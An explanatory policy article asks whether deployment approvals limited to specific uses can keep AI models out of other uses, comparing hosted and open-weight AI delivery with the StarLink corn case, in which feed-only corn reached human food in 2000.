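# Can deployment approvals limited to specific uses keep AI models out of other uses?

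## What a use-limited approval is

A use-limited approval is permission to sell or deploy a product for named uses only, or for all uses except named ones. The same product can serve both permitted and forbidden uses. Under terms like those the US Environmental Protection Agency set for StarLink corn, a farmer may grow the corn and sell it as cattle feed, but nobody may mill it into flour for people. Similarly, the same artificial intelligence model might find software flaws for someone who wants to repair them or for someone who wants to use them to break in. A government, or the company that built the model, may want to permit the repairs and forbid the break-ins. That limit then has to remain effective after thousands of customers have bought access.

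A ban, by contrast, stops anyone from using the product for any purpose. Full approval lets buyers use it for any lawful purpose. A user-limited approval names people or organisations instead of purposes. According to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 model this way in 2026, to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request. Regulators often limit users as a proxy for limiting uses, since a list of names is easier to check than a list of purposes. But the proxy is imprecise, because a vetted company can still use the product for a forbidden purpose, and many people who aren't on the list want it for something harmless.

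Regulators usually approve a product for some uses and not others because its benefit in one use is clear while its risk in another is unresolved. Refusing approval entirely would lose the benefit, and approving every use would mean accepting the risk, so the regulator allows sales where the evidence is good and waits on the rest. The drawback is that the product is then on the market in quantity, and all of it can physically be put to the forbidden use.

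### What has to be true for the split to work

A regulator who grants such an approval relies on five conditions.

A use-limited approval works only if the approved uses can be told apart from other uses. Corn in a cattle trough is easy to distinguish from corn in a taco shell, but a request to find the weak point in a piece of code may read the same whether it comes from a defender or an attacker. Telling uses apart is harder with a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many kinds of task, including tasks its maker did not plan for.

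A use-limited approval requires someone to be able to keep the restricted product separate from the unrestricted supply. The grain trade calls this segregation. When it fails, lots mix until nobody can tell them apart by origin, which is called commingling. Software companies segregate by technical means, such as separate accounts, separate versions of a model, or a safety classifier. A safety classifier is a second AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks or reroutes those in restricted categories.

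A use-limited approval can work only if leakage is detectable. Leakage is the movement of an approved product, or its capabilities, into a use or to a user the approval excludes. Finding it after the product is on sale (post-market detection) takes testing, monitoring or reports. Testing works best when the restricted product has a marker, such as a protein or a dye, that shows it is present. AI output has had no dependable marker of this kind. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for aviation-style certification of AI models, pointed out that researchers already struggled to tell whether a machine had written a text, let alone which machine.

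Somebody has to be legally responsible for leaks and have enough money for that responsibility to matter. The regulator also has to be able to withdraw the product. Both depend heavily on detection, because if a leak can't be traced, nobody can prove who is responsible and the regulator can't tell which product to withdraw.

### How AI models reach their users

Whether an AI company can meet those conditions depends largely on how it delivers the model, and specifically on who holds the model's weights. A model consists of its weights, which are a very large file of numbers, and the software to run them.

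With hosted access, the company runs the model, and users send it requests, or prompts, over the internet through an app or an API, an interface that lets a customer's own software talk to the model. Every prompt and answer passes through the company's systems, so the company can refuse a single request or close an account. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reserves the right in its usage policy to warn, throttle, suspend or cut off a customer it suspects of a violation, and its products can also block some outputs in real time.

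A provider can see a request without being able to tell what it is for. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company's policy page for its most capable systems, explains that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. For those models, Anthropic therefore keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days by default and runs automated checks over them. A temporary exception lets eligible business customers use its generally available models with no retention. Classifiers still run on that traffic, but there is no stored history in which to look for misuse across requests. Anthropic planned to start phasing in a replacement for the exception in the autumn of 2026, combining automated monitoring with the option of keeping the stored data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls.

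Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resell Claude through their cloud platforms, and a company that already keeps its data with one of them may prefer to buy there. Until recently, this could leave the maker unable to see how those customers used the model. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that on Amazon's Bedrock service, the prompts and answers for every earlier model stayed within Amazon's systems. That arrangement ended with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Technical documentation from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, shows that customers who requested Fable 5 on the default data setting got the status "unavailable", and that the only permitted mode was sharing data with the provider. A maker can therefore see how its model is used through a reseller if it negotiates for that access, as Anthropic did.

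Responsibility for switching off access is shared on these platforms. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models while they run, describes how cloud companies grant and revoke access by organisation, project or individual API key. These controls let companies specify quite precisely who can use a model, but do little to restrict the purposes it is used for.

Some customers build products on a model and sell them to others. Suppose a software firm buys access and sells clinics a tool that writes up consultations. The model's maker sees what the firm's software sends, but it may never learn which clinic is behind a request or what a doctor does with the answer. If it cuts off the firm's access key, every clinic loses the tool at once. Contracts partly address this problem. In an archived version of its commercial terms, Anthropic requires customers to tell their own users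 that factual statements need independent checking, and limits both customers and users to the countries it supports. For anything beyond such terms, the maker depends on its customers to police their own customers.

Anybody can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on suitable hardware. After that, the developer can't see how the model is used or switch it off. The developer's only remaining control is the licence, and *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports substantial doubts in the existing literature about whether anyone can enforce the use policies that developers attach. In 2024, NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* set out ways the US government could intervene before weights are published. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration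 (NTIA) is an agency of the Commerce Department. One option was structured access, with rules on who may run a model, retrain it or build it into other products. Others were releasing a model in widening stages and officially reviewing its licence before its weights are published. One drawback the agency listed is that the risk persists despite US restrictions if other countries that can build such models leave theirs unrestricted.

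Keeping a model's weights on the developer's servers does not entirely contain its abilities either. In distillation, a developer trains another model on the first model's outputs so that it acquires some of the same abilities, which doesn't require access to the weights.

### What an approval for AI might permit

Most proposals for AI approvals borrow from the regulation of aircraft and medicines. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a government licence that depends at least partly on required experiments. They warn that a simple version would fit the most advanced AI badly. The proposals differ a good deal in how much they concern uses.

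*Certified Safe* proposes that developers apply to a regulator before training a model above some threshold of computing power. The developer and regulator would agree on safety requirements and the tests for meeting them. At the end of the process, the regulator would issue a "model deployment card" setting out the conditions under which the developer may deploy the model. All other deployment would be illegal. Requirements would vary by deployment category, much as they do between classes of aircraft. For example, a model used only by trusted employees inside a laboratory might face fewer tests for bias than a public chatbot.

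A developer whose model fails a requirement could either change the model and repeat a large sample of the tests already done, or change the planned deployment so that the requirement no longer applies. According to the proposal, applicants may prefer to change the deployment. Narrow approvals would then tend to go to models that had failed a requirement for wider approval, so the models with use limits would be the ones where leakage into other uses matters most.

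*Certified Safe* classes unsanctioned deployment as a "deep" problem, one that needs significant further work before the scheme could succeed. A company might replace the certified model with a different one, or secretly run an uncertified model on its own premises. The paper proposes inspections, whistleblower protection, fines and the power to revoke in response. But all four of its enforcement challenges concern developers who cheat, not customers who put a lawfully deployed model to a forbidden use.

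Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, makes the intended use central to approval. The regulator approves a deployment, written as S = (M, D, A, H, C, U): the model, its data, the actions open to it, the human oversight, the technical controls and the intended use. Assessors score the deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with human goals and rules, effects on third parties, control, and auditability. Each score must reach a threshold that the jurisdiction sets for that field of use, so good accuracy cannot make up for a missing off-switch. (For the thresholds to make sense, a high risk score has to mean low risk, although Saparning defines the score as the probability and severity of harm.) In safety-critical fields, the lower end of each score's confidence interval must also reach the threshold.

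The outcome is approval, approval with conditions, or denial. An approved deployment gets a digitally signed certificate stating its permitted scope, any conditions and an expiry date, and the issuer can revoke it if the system changes beyond that scope. A model could be certified for one clinical task in a hospital but have no permission for another task there. Saparning expects insurers to do much of the enforcing by refusing to cover deployments without a valid certificate.

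Of the proposals, this one describes most exactly what a use-limited approval for AI would look like, but it is weaker on preventing leakage into other uses. A hospital could look up whether it has permission, and cryptographic fingerprints would expose anyone who later altered the evidence. Neither helps much if staff start using the system for something else and the logs do not record the purpose.

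Anthropic (2026), itself a developer, proposed an Advanced AI Framework in June that contains no list of permitted uses. Developers would instead test for catastrophic risks and bring in outside evaluators, a regime that the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, likens to that of the Federal Aviation Administration. A government agency could fine a company that deployed a model with inadequately mitigated risks, or bar it from further deployments until it corrected the violation. The agency could require limits on the use of, and access to, deployed models only "in extreme cases". Use limits would therefore come after a model was already in circulation, when the five conditions are hardest to meet.

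### Models, uses or companies

These designs reflect a dispute over whether rules should apply to models or to their uses. Those who favour regulating uses argue that harm happens in applications and that general tools need room to develop, so they would rather regulate AI in healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2024), warned that if the law makes the creators of general tools liable, only big businesses with large legal teams will be able to create them. The venture capital firm a16z, which has a financial stake in the outcome, compares a model to a hammer, arguing that the law punishes the person who hits someone and has no separate regime for how to make hammers. The comparison fits hosted models less well, because a company that hosts a model can often monitor and stop its use, while a hammer manufacturer can't.

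The case for regulating AI models themselves starts with harms that users can't prevent. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, gives as examples models that start sexual conversations with children, models that make it easier to build a biological weapon, and models that might escape human control. Only the developer can fix these problems, so a rule for users or intermediaries would not address them.

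In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) accept much of that but reject both models and uses as the starting point for regulation, at least for the most advanced systems. Rules on models need a threshold, and the usual one, the computing power spent on training, becomes less useful over time. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 set its threshold at 10^26 operations. In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below the threshold but beat many larger ones at coding and mathematics. Rules on uses can cover too much. A Texas bill, HB 1709, covered AI that had a material effect on someone's access to a job, and Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that an employer might have had to write an impact assessment before posting a vacancy on social media. Lawmakers would also have to foresee the technology's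 important uses, which even its developers cannot do.

They would attach the rules to companies instead, for example to any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They base their argument on a comparison between banks and drugs. Little that a manufacturer does after shipping a pill can make the pill more dangerous, so regulators can examine the product. A bank provides its service continuously, and a failure inside the bank can make a safe product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank.

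A use-limited approval sets terms on how a model may be used, but who can enforce them depends on how the model is released. For a hosted model, usually only the company running the servers can apply the terms, and it must keep doing so for as long as the model is on sale, much as a bank must keep following the terms of its licence. Downloadable weights are more like a pill, because the maker has to build in any safeguards before release.

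## StarLink corn: how a feed-only approval reached food

StarLink was a yellow corn that Plant Genetic Systems, a biotechnology company, had engineered to make its own insecticide. In May 1998 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approved it for animal feed and industrial uses such as ethanol, but not for human food. A seed maker, like a developer that releases downloadable model weights, can't see what customers do with its product, so these limits depended on seed dealers, farmers and grain merchants. In September 2000 a laboratory found StarLink DNA in supermarket taco shells. By then the corn had probably been in the food supply for about a year, according to *The Gene Food Segregation Fantasy* (O'Reilly, 2001), an investigation for Fortune magazine.

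### The allergy question

The insecticide was a protein called Cry9C, which comes from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) and kills the European corn borer, a caterpillar that damages corn. Farmers had used Bt sprays on food crops for more than 30 years without known harm to people, and other Bt corns were already on the market. But Cry9C was unusually resistant to digestion and heat. EPA's *Bacillus Thuringiensis Subspecies tolworthi Cry9C Protein* (1998) describes tests in which it withstood four hours in pepsin, a stomach enzyme, at a pH of 2, and was unaffected by ten minutes at 90 °C.

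In a food allergy, an early exposure primes the immune system and a later one triggers the reaction. A protein that survives cooking and digestion intact has more opportunity to do both. Few digestion-resistant proteins are allergens (University of Hawai‘i at Manoa, 2014), but Cry9C's resistance raised the odds that it was one.

Cry9C's amino acid sequence didn't resemble that of any known allergen, and a very large dose, 3,760 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, killed none of the test animals. But a poisoning test can't rule out an allergy. According to EPA's *White Paper Concerning Dietary Exposure to Cry9C Protein Produced by StarLink Corn* (2008), there was no definitive way to predict whether a protein would cause a food allergy if its source had no history of causing one, and no established animal test. Another animal study, which the company itself had submitted, suggested that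 Cry9C might cause an allergy.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that campaigns against regulation, read the digestion results more favourably. Its *Biotech After the Recall* argued that Cry9C eventually broke down at normal stomach acidity and resisted digestion only in slightly less acidic conditions, and that EPA could reasonably have approved the corn for food. But when EPA asked its outside scientific advisers in February 2000 whether Cry9C was a potential food allergen, they found no evidence either way.

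Under US law, that uncertainty counted against food use. Pesticide law, which covered StarLink because the plant made a pesticide, let EPA weigh benefits against risks. Food law required Plant Genetic Systems to show a "reasonable certainty" that residues would do no harm. The company had applied in April 1997 for approval with no limit on use. By November, with the allergy question still open, it had asked for a temporary exemption for feed only, and in April 1998 it limited its main petition to feed as well. *The StarLink Situation*, an Iowa State University account by Harl, Ginder and colleagues, describes a "gold rush" among biotech firms at the time. A partial approval let the company start selling while it gathered more data.

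EPA separated feed use from food use through its rules on tolerances, which are legal limits on pesticide residues in food. It exempted Cry9C from needing a tolerance in feed, and in the meat, milk, poultry and eggs of animals that ate the feed. For human food it granted neither a tolerance nor an exemption, so any trace of Cry9C made a food illegal to sell. EPA normally requires a test method so that inspectors can enforce a tolerance, but it decided that none was necessary for Cry9C because the exemption set no numerical limit. Regulators had no test with which to enforce the ban on Cry9C in human food.

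### The terms and who had to enforce them

EPA (1998) registered StarLink corn only for animal feed, non-food industrial use and seed production. The same limit applied to any other corn grown within 660 feet (about 200 metres) of StarLink, since StarLink pollen could fertilise it. The label, which had the force of federal law, also barred the grain from international trade.

The best-known safeguard, a signed promise from each grower to keep the grain out of food, isn't in the notice. But *The StarLink Case*, by Taylor and Tick, lists it as a condition of the May 1998 approval, citing a 2001 EPA fact sheet. Harl and colleagues also describe it as part of the agreement. The table shows who had to carry out each term and who could check that it was done.

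| Term | Who had to carry it out | Who could check |
|---|---|---|
| Grain goes only to feed, non-food industry or seed | Growers, and whoever bought from them | States on the farm; the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) once food was on sale |
| Same limit on all corn within 660 feet | Growers, and neighbours with fields inside the strip | States |
| Signed grower agreements | The company, through seed dealers | EPA |
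| Restrictions printed on the label and in material supplied with the seed | The company and the seed firms it licensed | EPA and the states |
| No more than 109,000 acres for feed and industry, and 11,000 for seed | The company | EPA, from the company's sales reports |
| Database of seed sales by state and county | The company | EPA, once a year |
| A nearby refuge of non-Bt corn | Growers, on the company's instructions | States |

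The refuge was meant to slow the evolution of insects that could survive Cry9C and had nothing to do with food safety. Much of the notice dealt with insect resistance. The registration was due to expire in May 1999, and to have the expiry date removed, the company had to report on ten subjects, all about insects. It didn't have to report where the harvest went. EPA could use the county database to see where farmers had bought StarLink seed, but the database wouldn't identify the buyers of their grain.

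The division of duties made that gap harder to fill. As Taylor and Tick explain, EPA was responsible for making sure the company and growers followed the terms, while the states were primarily responsible for enforcing pesticide rules on farms. FDA had to remove StarLink from food in commerce. The Department of Agriculture had reviewed whether the plant threatened other crops. EPA and the states had very limited resources for inspections, and FDA had no field resources for routine monitoring of biotech crops. Farmers had also long resisted having government inspectors on their land.

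In practice, EPA relied on the company, Plant Genetic Systems, which its notice made "liable for the actions of its customers". The sanction EPA named was canceling the registration, which would stop future planting but not retrieve grain already sold. Growers faced an even milder penalty from the company. Under an April 2000 version of the grower agreement, a farmer who broke the terms would lose the opportunity to use StarLink in 2001.

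### From 9,000 acres to 350,000

The limit seems to have held in the first season, 1998, when farmers planted only 9,018 acres. *StarLink Corn Containment Program* (Gadsby, 2001), written for the company that by then owned StarLink, reports that records show the grain went to cattle.

In February 1999, EPA accepted changes to the terms on expiry date, permitted uses, acreage and refuge (EPA 1999). Farmers planted 247,694 acres of StarLink that year, more than twice the original cap. In 2000 they planted 350,420 acres, only 0.43% of US corn. By EPA's figures, StarLink never exceeded 1.5% of the corn in any state. Iowa had the most, with about 135,000 acres in 2000.

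AgrEvo bought the business in October 1998, and a merger later made AgrEvo part of Aventis CropScience. These companies licensed the StarLink trait to seed firms, which bred it into their own varieties. By January 2000, 15 firms offered 33 StarLink hybrids, although the National Corn Growers Association counted 29 hybrids from 11 firms. Garst Seed Company in Iowa produced the vast majority of the seed. It relied heavily on farmers who worked as dealers in the winter, selling to relatives and neighbours. EPA's restrictions therefore had to pass from Aventis through Garst and its part-time dealers to more than 3,000 growers.

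Many of the people in that chain expected the food ban to be temporary, and a dealer who believed it would end by the next harvest had little reason to lose a sale over it. AgrEvo petitioned for food use in November 1998, six months after the feed approval, and told the trade in a press release carried by SeedQuest that a wider registration was "anticipated this year". O'Reilly found that officials at Garst and Aventis later implied that this expectation explained any failure to keep their promises to EPA.

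### How the grain got out

A farmer follows a pesticide's label while spraying, and some of the residue washes off or breaks down before anyone eats the crop. Cry9C was inside the grain, so the restriction had to apply until the grain's final use. Taylor and Tick point out that the farmer was the only person in the supply chain who knew for certain what the corn was and which rules applied to it, but controlled it only until the first sale. After that, merchants mixed it with other corn without regard to its legal status.

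Many farmers didn't know the rules either. O'Reilly found that hundreds had told reporters or officials that the dealer never said they were buying StarLink. Ralph Klemme, head of the agriculture committee in the Iowa House of Representatives, bought the seed and said nobody had mentioned the food ban. Tom Miller, Iowa's attorney general, said that "the vast majority" of farmers had signed no form accepting the limits. A few weeks after the taco-shell story broke, some received forms that were apparently backdated to before spring planting. Aventis denied any part in sending them. Garst's president declined to discuss the matter, citing possible litigation, but Garst said it had sent StarLink farmers 15 mailings.

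The paperwork that came with the seed gave farmers little guidance on keeping the corn out of human food. Harl and colleagues reproduce what appears to be the text of the bag tag. It warned in capital letters that the wrong herbicide could destroy the crop, but it didn't mention human food and referred farmers to a separate guide for other details. At least one seller's order form allowed customers to grow grain "for feeding or processing". Corn processing includes milling for food, so a farmer could have followed the order form and broken federal law.

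Some growers who had been told about the restrictions forgot them, according to John Wichtrich, an Aventis vice president. He said StarLink often occupied a small section of a larger farm, and farmers sometimes harvested everything together. In 2000 the average grower had a little over 100 acres of it. To keep it apart, growers would have had to harvest and store it separately during the busiest weeks of the year, for grain that brought no higher price. Gadsby's figures for the 2000 crop include 6.5 million bushels of ordinary corn that StarLink growers had mixed with restricted corn on their own farms.

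Grain usually goes from the farm to an elevator, a depot that buys corn from many farmers, stores it in shared bins and resells it. Elevator managers had no reason to suspect that a delivery was StarLink unless the farmer told them. Many farmers stored their 1999 corn until just before the 2000 harvest, so elevators received a lot of old StarLink in a short period. From the 2000 harvest, 6.35 million bushels of grain grown from StarLink seed left farms before Aventis began buying up the crop on 29 September. About 3.8 million of those bushels went to elevators serving feed and industrial buyers, but 2.5 million went to elevators that handled grain for mixed uses or shipped it onwards.

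Mixing StarLink with other corn diluted it but greatly increased the amount of corn that contained it. Gadsby estimates the 1999 StarLink harvest at 37.5 million bushels and the dilution at up to one part in 100. If a fifth of that harvest had entered the general supply at that ratio, it would have tainted 750 million bushels, or roughly 7% of the corn in the commodity grain system.

Corn sold for an approved use could still end up in food. EPA's notice listed ethanol as a permitted use, but the Corn Refiners Association said its members made ethanol and food in the same plants at the same time. StarLink was therefore barred from those plants, and the refiners had kept it on a list of unwanted varieties since 1998. A grower selling to an ethanol plant needed to know whether it also made food.

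Pollen carried the trait into corn whose owners had never bought StarLink. The 660-foot strip was reasonable by seed-trade standards. The *Bt Plant-Pesticides Biopesticides Registration Action Document*, a regulatory review of Bt crops, notes that growers of high-purity foundation seed generally needed the same separation. But a strip around one farmer's field could cover part of another's, and Aventis eventually identified 2,079 neighbours of StarLink growers with corn inside the strip. The rule restricted their crop too, but they had signed nothing, and Miller didn't believe that most producers knew about the requirement. Neighbours had no reliable way to tell whether StarLink had pollinated their corn, and would have sold it as usual.

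The last route began before planting, with seed sold as ordinary corn. In November 2000 Garst confirmed that a hybrid it had produced in 1998 and sold this way contained the Cry9C protein. "We do not know how it got there," its president said in the Los Angeles Times' *StarLink Protein Discovered in Another Variety of Corn*. Aventis later identified 502 farmers who had grown such hybrids in 2000. Not even the farmers knew that this corn contained Cry9C, so nobody in the supply chain could have kept it out of food without a test.

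### The December 1999 survey

Aventis and the government had a warning that StarLink could reach food well before it was found in taco shells. The company had promised EPA a statistically significant survey of whether growers were complying. A December 1999 survey of 230 StarLink farmers found that two had sold their corn for food or export. About 29 others (12.6%) said they didn't know what had happened to their corn after they sold it.

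Those figures probably understate how much of the corn was sold for forbidden uses. An Aventis executive told O'Reilly that Garst had carried out the promised survey right after the harvest, when most of the corn was still on farms. Growers who hadn't sold their corn yet couldn't report a forbidden sale, and much of the 1999 crop didn't leave the farm until the following summer. The "don't know" answers were arguably the more worrying result, because the approval depended on growers choosing a suitable buyer.

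Neither Aventis nor the government stopped sales. Between the survey and the taco-shell test, Taylor and Tick's chronology lists no warning to elevators, no attempt to trace the grain and no inspection. Farmers planted 41% more StarLink in 2000 than in 1999. The grower agreement dated April 2000 may have been an attempt to tighten control, but it came late in the buying season. A year earlier, farmers had bought nearly all their seed by mid-April. The public learned of the survey in September 2001, when the New York Times reported on a government document that described it.

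### Carelessness or the commodity system

EPA at first blamed Aventis. In his October 2000 announcement, *Statement by Stephen Johnson EPA Deputy Assistant Administrator for Pesticides Regarding StarLink Corn*, Johnson said that the company was responsible for keeping the corn in feed and "clearly" had not done so. Much evidence supports this view. Aventis executives hinted to O'Reilly that they had not monitored Garst carefully, and collecting signatures before handing over seed requires no new technology. The company also had a reason not to emphasize the restrictions. Neil Harl, the lead author of the Iowa State account, asked who would buy seed that came with a 660-foot buffer and special storage after the harvest.

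The rival explanation is that no amount of care would have worked, because the US grain trade mixes corn by design. Azteca Milling, which supplied the flour for the taco shells, said it bought only from farmers under contract to grow varieties on its own list. That list included no genetically modified corn, but StarLink still got in. Grower agreements would also have done little to stop pollen from reaching neighbouring land or Cry9C from getting into other seed. Those two sources accounted for 20.8 million bushels of mixed corn in 2000, though at low concentrations, compared with 49.1 million bushels from StarLink seed.

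The two explanations account for different parts of the failure. Poor execution largely explains how much StarLink escaped, since most of the Cry9C was in grain from farmers who had knowingly or unknowingly bought the seed. It doesn't explain how so small a crop could taint so much corn. Suppose that the only 1999 growers who sold into food or export were the two in 230 who admitted it, and that their harvests were of average size. Scaled up to the whole crop, their sales would come to about 326,000 bushels. Mixed with other corn at one part in 100, that would still have tainted more than 30 million bushels, when the legal limit in food was zero. Better stewardship could have considerably reduced the amount that escaped, but it could hardly have met that limit.

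A feed-only crop may still have been possible. Grain companies can preserve a crop's identity from farm to buyer, and Taylor and Tick expect them to do so when buyers will pay extra for it. StarLink growers bore the cost of segregation but received no premium. EPA could have made approval depend on a working test, named buyers and payments to growers for keeping the corn separate, although Taylor and Tick questioned whether it had clear legal authority to demand all of this. Johnson later conceded to O'Reilly that the split approval had been "a dumb idea". Harl and colleagues concluded more narrowly that regulators should generally not approve a variety for only one use unless the grain system is ready to segregate it. In 1998 the system was not ready, but EPA let the company begin selling StarLink.

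## StarLink corn: detection, recall and removal

Campaigners discovered that StarLink corn had entered the food supply. In July 2000 Genetically Engineered Food Alert, a coalition of environmental and food safety groups, began pressing American companies to drop genetically engineered ingredients. It commissioned tests of groceries from a laboratory, Genetic ID, which found StarLink DNA in Kraft's Taco Bell taco shells from a supermarket in the Washington area. The Washington Post reported the result on 18 September 2000, 28 months after EPA approved the corn for feed.

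Some government officials doubted the finding. As Taylor and Tick explain, FDA couldn't immediately repeat the laboratory's work or look for StarLink in other foods, because EPA had not required the company to supply a test. FDA eventually developed a test method with help from Aventis. On 26 October, more than five weeks after the newspaper story, FDA told its field offices to collect foods made from yellow corn and test them for StarLink DNA.

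A test for grain wasn't hard to make. By the end of September, Azteca Milling, which had supplied the flour for the taco shells, was planning to screen its corn with a new kit from Strategic Diagnostics. EPA could probably have had such a kit in 1998 if it had asked for one.

### Testing the grain

The kits detect the Cry9C protein. *Testing for StarLink Corn* (2002), the US Department of Agriculture's instructions for grain inspectors, explains how to use them. The inspector grinds about 800 kernels in a blender, adds water, shakes the mixture and stands a paper strip in a little of the liquid for five or ten minutes. One red line shows the strip is working, and a second shows Cry9C is present. Most approved strips can detect one StarLink kernel among 800.

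Testing more kernels raises the chance of detecting StarLink in a lot. If a share *p* of the kernels are StarLink, a kernel picked at random has a probability of 1 − *p* of being something else. The probability that *n* kernels are all something else is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so a sample of *n* kernels detects StarLink with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

In January 2001 FDA recommended that mills test 2,400 kernels from each shipment of yellow corn, in three batches of 800. If any batch tested positive, the mill should send the whole lot to feed or industrial use. For a lot that is 0.19% StarLink, the formula gives a chance of 1 − 0.9981^2400, or 99%, that the sample contains at least one StarLink kernel, matching FDA's figure. The table shows how often lots would pass, by FDA's calculations.

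| StarLink in the lot | Chance that 800 kernels miss it | Chance that 2,400 kernels miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 92.3% | 78.7% |
| 0.05% | 67.0% | 30.1% |
| 0.10% | 44.9% | 9.1% |
| 0.19% | 21.8% | 1.0% |
| 0.43% | 3.2% | 0.003% |

The last row represents the whole US crop of 2000, when StarLink took up 0.43% of corn acres. Assuming average yields, if the grain trade had mixed StarLink evenly into the harvest, the test would have missed only about one lot in 31,000, and almost no US yellow corn would have qualified for food. In practice, most lots passed because the mixing was uneven.

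FDA's calculation assumes that StarLink kernels are scattered at random through the lot, that the sample represents the whole load and that the laboratory work adds no error. If the StarLink sits in one corner of a truck, a careless sample can miss it. A single stray kernel left in a bucket could also lead an inspector to reject a clean lot.

No sample can show that a lot contains no StarLink. Three clean strips give 99% confidence only that the lot is no more than about 0.2% StarLink. A ship's cargo that was 0.1% StarLink could hold millions of StarLink kernels and would still pass 9% of the time. Testing it again at the next stop would reduce the chance of it passing both times to 0.8%. These calculations are possible because every StarLink kernel contains the marker, an advantage that filters for AI requests don't have.

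The FDA said it was not setting a permitted level. Any Cry9C in food remained illegal, but mills could enforce that rule only at levels the test strips could detect.

### Recalls and buybacks

Kraft recalled its taco shells on 22 September, after further tests confirmed the result. Safeway, ConAgra and Mission Foods soon recalled products too. *StarLink* (Lin, Price and Allen, 2002) counts nearly 300 recalled foods, including more than 80 kinds of taco shell and nearly 100 products served in restaurants. Manufacturers withdrew many of these as a precaution, without having found StarLink in them. Kellogg shut a plant in Michigan because it couldn't guarantee that its corn was free of StarLink. Mission switched to white corn because StarLink was yellow, but in July 2001 the FDA found StarLink DNA in another company's white corn chips.

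The damage spread to businesses that had sold no StarLink and to uses that EPA had approved. The recall didn't cover the shells used in Taco Bell's restaurants, which came from a different supplier. The restaurants' sales still fell, according to the franchise owners, and in June 2001 the chain's parent company agreed to pay the owners $60 million. Tyson Foods stopped feeding StarLink to its chickens, even though this use was legal.

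On 26 September Aventis told distributors to stop selling the seed, and on 12 October, at EPA's urging, it gave up the seed's registration. That ended future planting but did not remove the 2000 harvest, which Aventis and USDA had announced a plan to buy on 29 September. USDA's Commodity Credit Corporation would pay growers the local price plus 25 cents a bushel for StarLink and for corn from the 660-foot strips around it, and Aventis would repay the government. Growers could also earn the premium by feeding the corn to their own animals or selling it to a feed buyer.

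Few growers sold to the government, which Lin and colleagues say had bought only 221,000 bushels by April 2001. But the wider effort to locate the grain moved quickly. By late October 2000, officials said they had traced all but 1.2 million of the crop's 80 million bushels. The 80 million evidently included corn from the strips.

The scheme didn't at first cover grain that had already left farms. An Aventis executive estimated that finding and buying back that part of the 2000 crop would cost $100 million. In January 2001 Aventis agreed with 17 states to reimburse farmers and grain elevators for the cost of detecting, sorting, shipping and marketing StarLink. A second agreement in July compensated farmers whose own crops StarLink had tainted. Palevitz's magazine commentary, *When Science Gets in the Way of Pet Agendas*, put the company's total clean-up bill at $1 billion, though the legal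 and commercial costs were still growing at the time.

The amount of mixed corn explains much of the expense. Lin and colleagues, economists at USDA, estimated how much of the 2000 crop could have become mixed near corn mills before the buyback began. They assumed that all the StarLink sold in each county with a mill and its neighbouring counties had mixed with all the other corn sold there. On that assumption, 2.6 million bushels of StarLink and strip corn would have tainted 124 million bushels of other corn, which they call an upper bound for those areas. Aventis put the mixed corn from the 1999 and 2000 crops at more than 430 million bushels nationally, based on what elevators reported when their grain tested positive.

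The grain industry told Lin and colleagues that between 5% and 10% of shipments tested positive. When one did, the elevator had to pay to ship it again, usually to a nearby feed buyer, and sometimes for the time the truck or railcar stood waiting. In the early months, StarLink corn sold for 7 to 12 cents a bushel less than StarLink-free corn, and occasionally for 20 cents less. The discount had almost disappeared by spring 2001, partly because Aventis was paying to redirect the grain. About 60% of US corn goes to animal feed, so the corn that mills rejected had a large legal market.

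The clean-up also had to reach the seed supply, or farmers would have unknowingly kept planting Cry9C. By April 2001, at least 78 seed companies had found Cry9C in their seed corn. USDA planned to spend $15 million to $20 million buying contaminated seed from small companies so they would not sell it for spring planting.

### Exports and the price of corn

Japan, the largest foreign buyer of US corn, had not approved StarLink for any use. In October 2000 a Japanese consumer group reported finding StarLink in snacks and animal feed. In November South Korea recalled 32,000 pounds of tortillas, and Japan accepted an American plan to test food corn before it was shipped.

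Japan had already begun testing its imports of feed corn. Between April and September 2000, 20 of 30 samples tested positive for StarLink, according to figures from the US embassy in Tokyo reproduced in *Estimating the Market Effect of a Food Scare* (Carter and Smith, 2006). Carter and Smith take this as evidence that StarLink was widespread months before the taco-shell story, though the half-yearly total doesn't show how many of the positive tests came before it.

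Sales of US corn for food and starch fell most. In the year from November 2000, Japan's purchases of US corn for starch fell by 39%, or 1.4 million tons. South Korea's imports of US corn for uses other than feed fell by 48% over the 17 months to March 2002, compared with a period that began a year earlier. But South Korea's total purchases of US corn rose slightly in the 2000/01 marketing year, because feed buyers kept buying.

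Lin and colleagues attribute most of the lost exports to other causes, including China's export subsidies and large harvests in Argentina and Brazil. Their price figures suggest that these causes were not entirely separate from StarLink. Japanese buyers paid $1.80 a ton more for South African corn than for American corn in 2000, and $18.60 more in 2001. South African corn contains more starch, but Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for corn free of StarLink also contributed to the higher price. Good foreign harvests made it easier for Japanese buyers to act on that preference by switching suppliers.

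Carter and Smith made the most careful estimate of StarLink's effect on domestic corn prices. They compared the price of corn with that of sorghum, another feed grain, to remove the effects of anything that moves both prices together. Comparing only corn prices before and after the discovery would also have picked up the effects of weather, harvests and demand. Sorghum has almost the same nutritional value as corn and had no genetically modified varieties, so buyers could use it to avoid StarLink.

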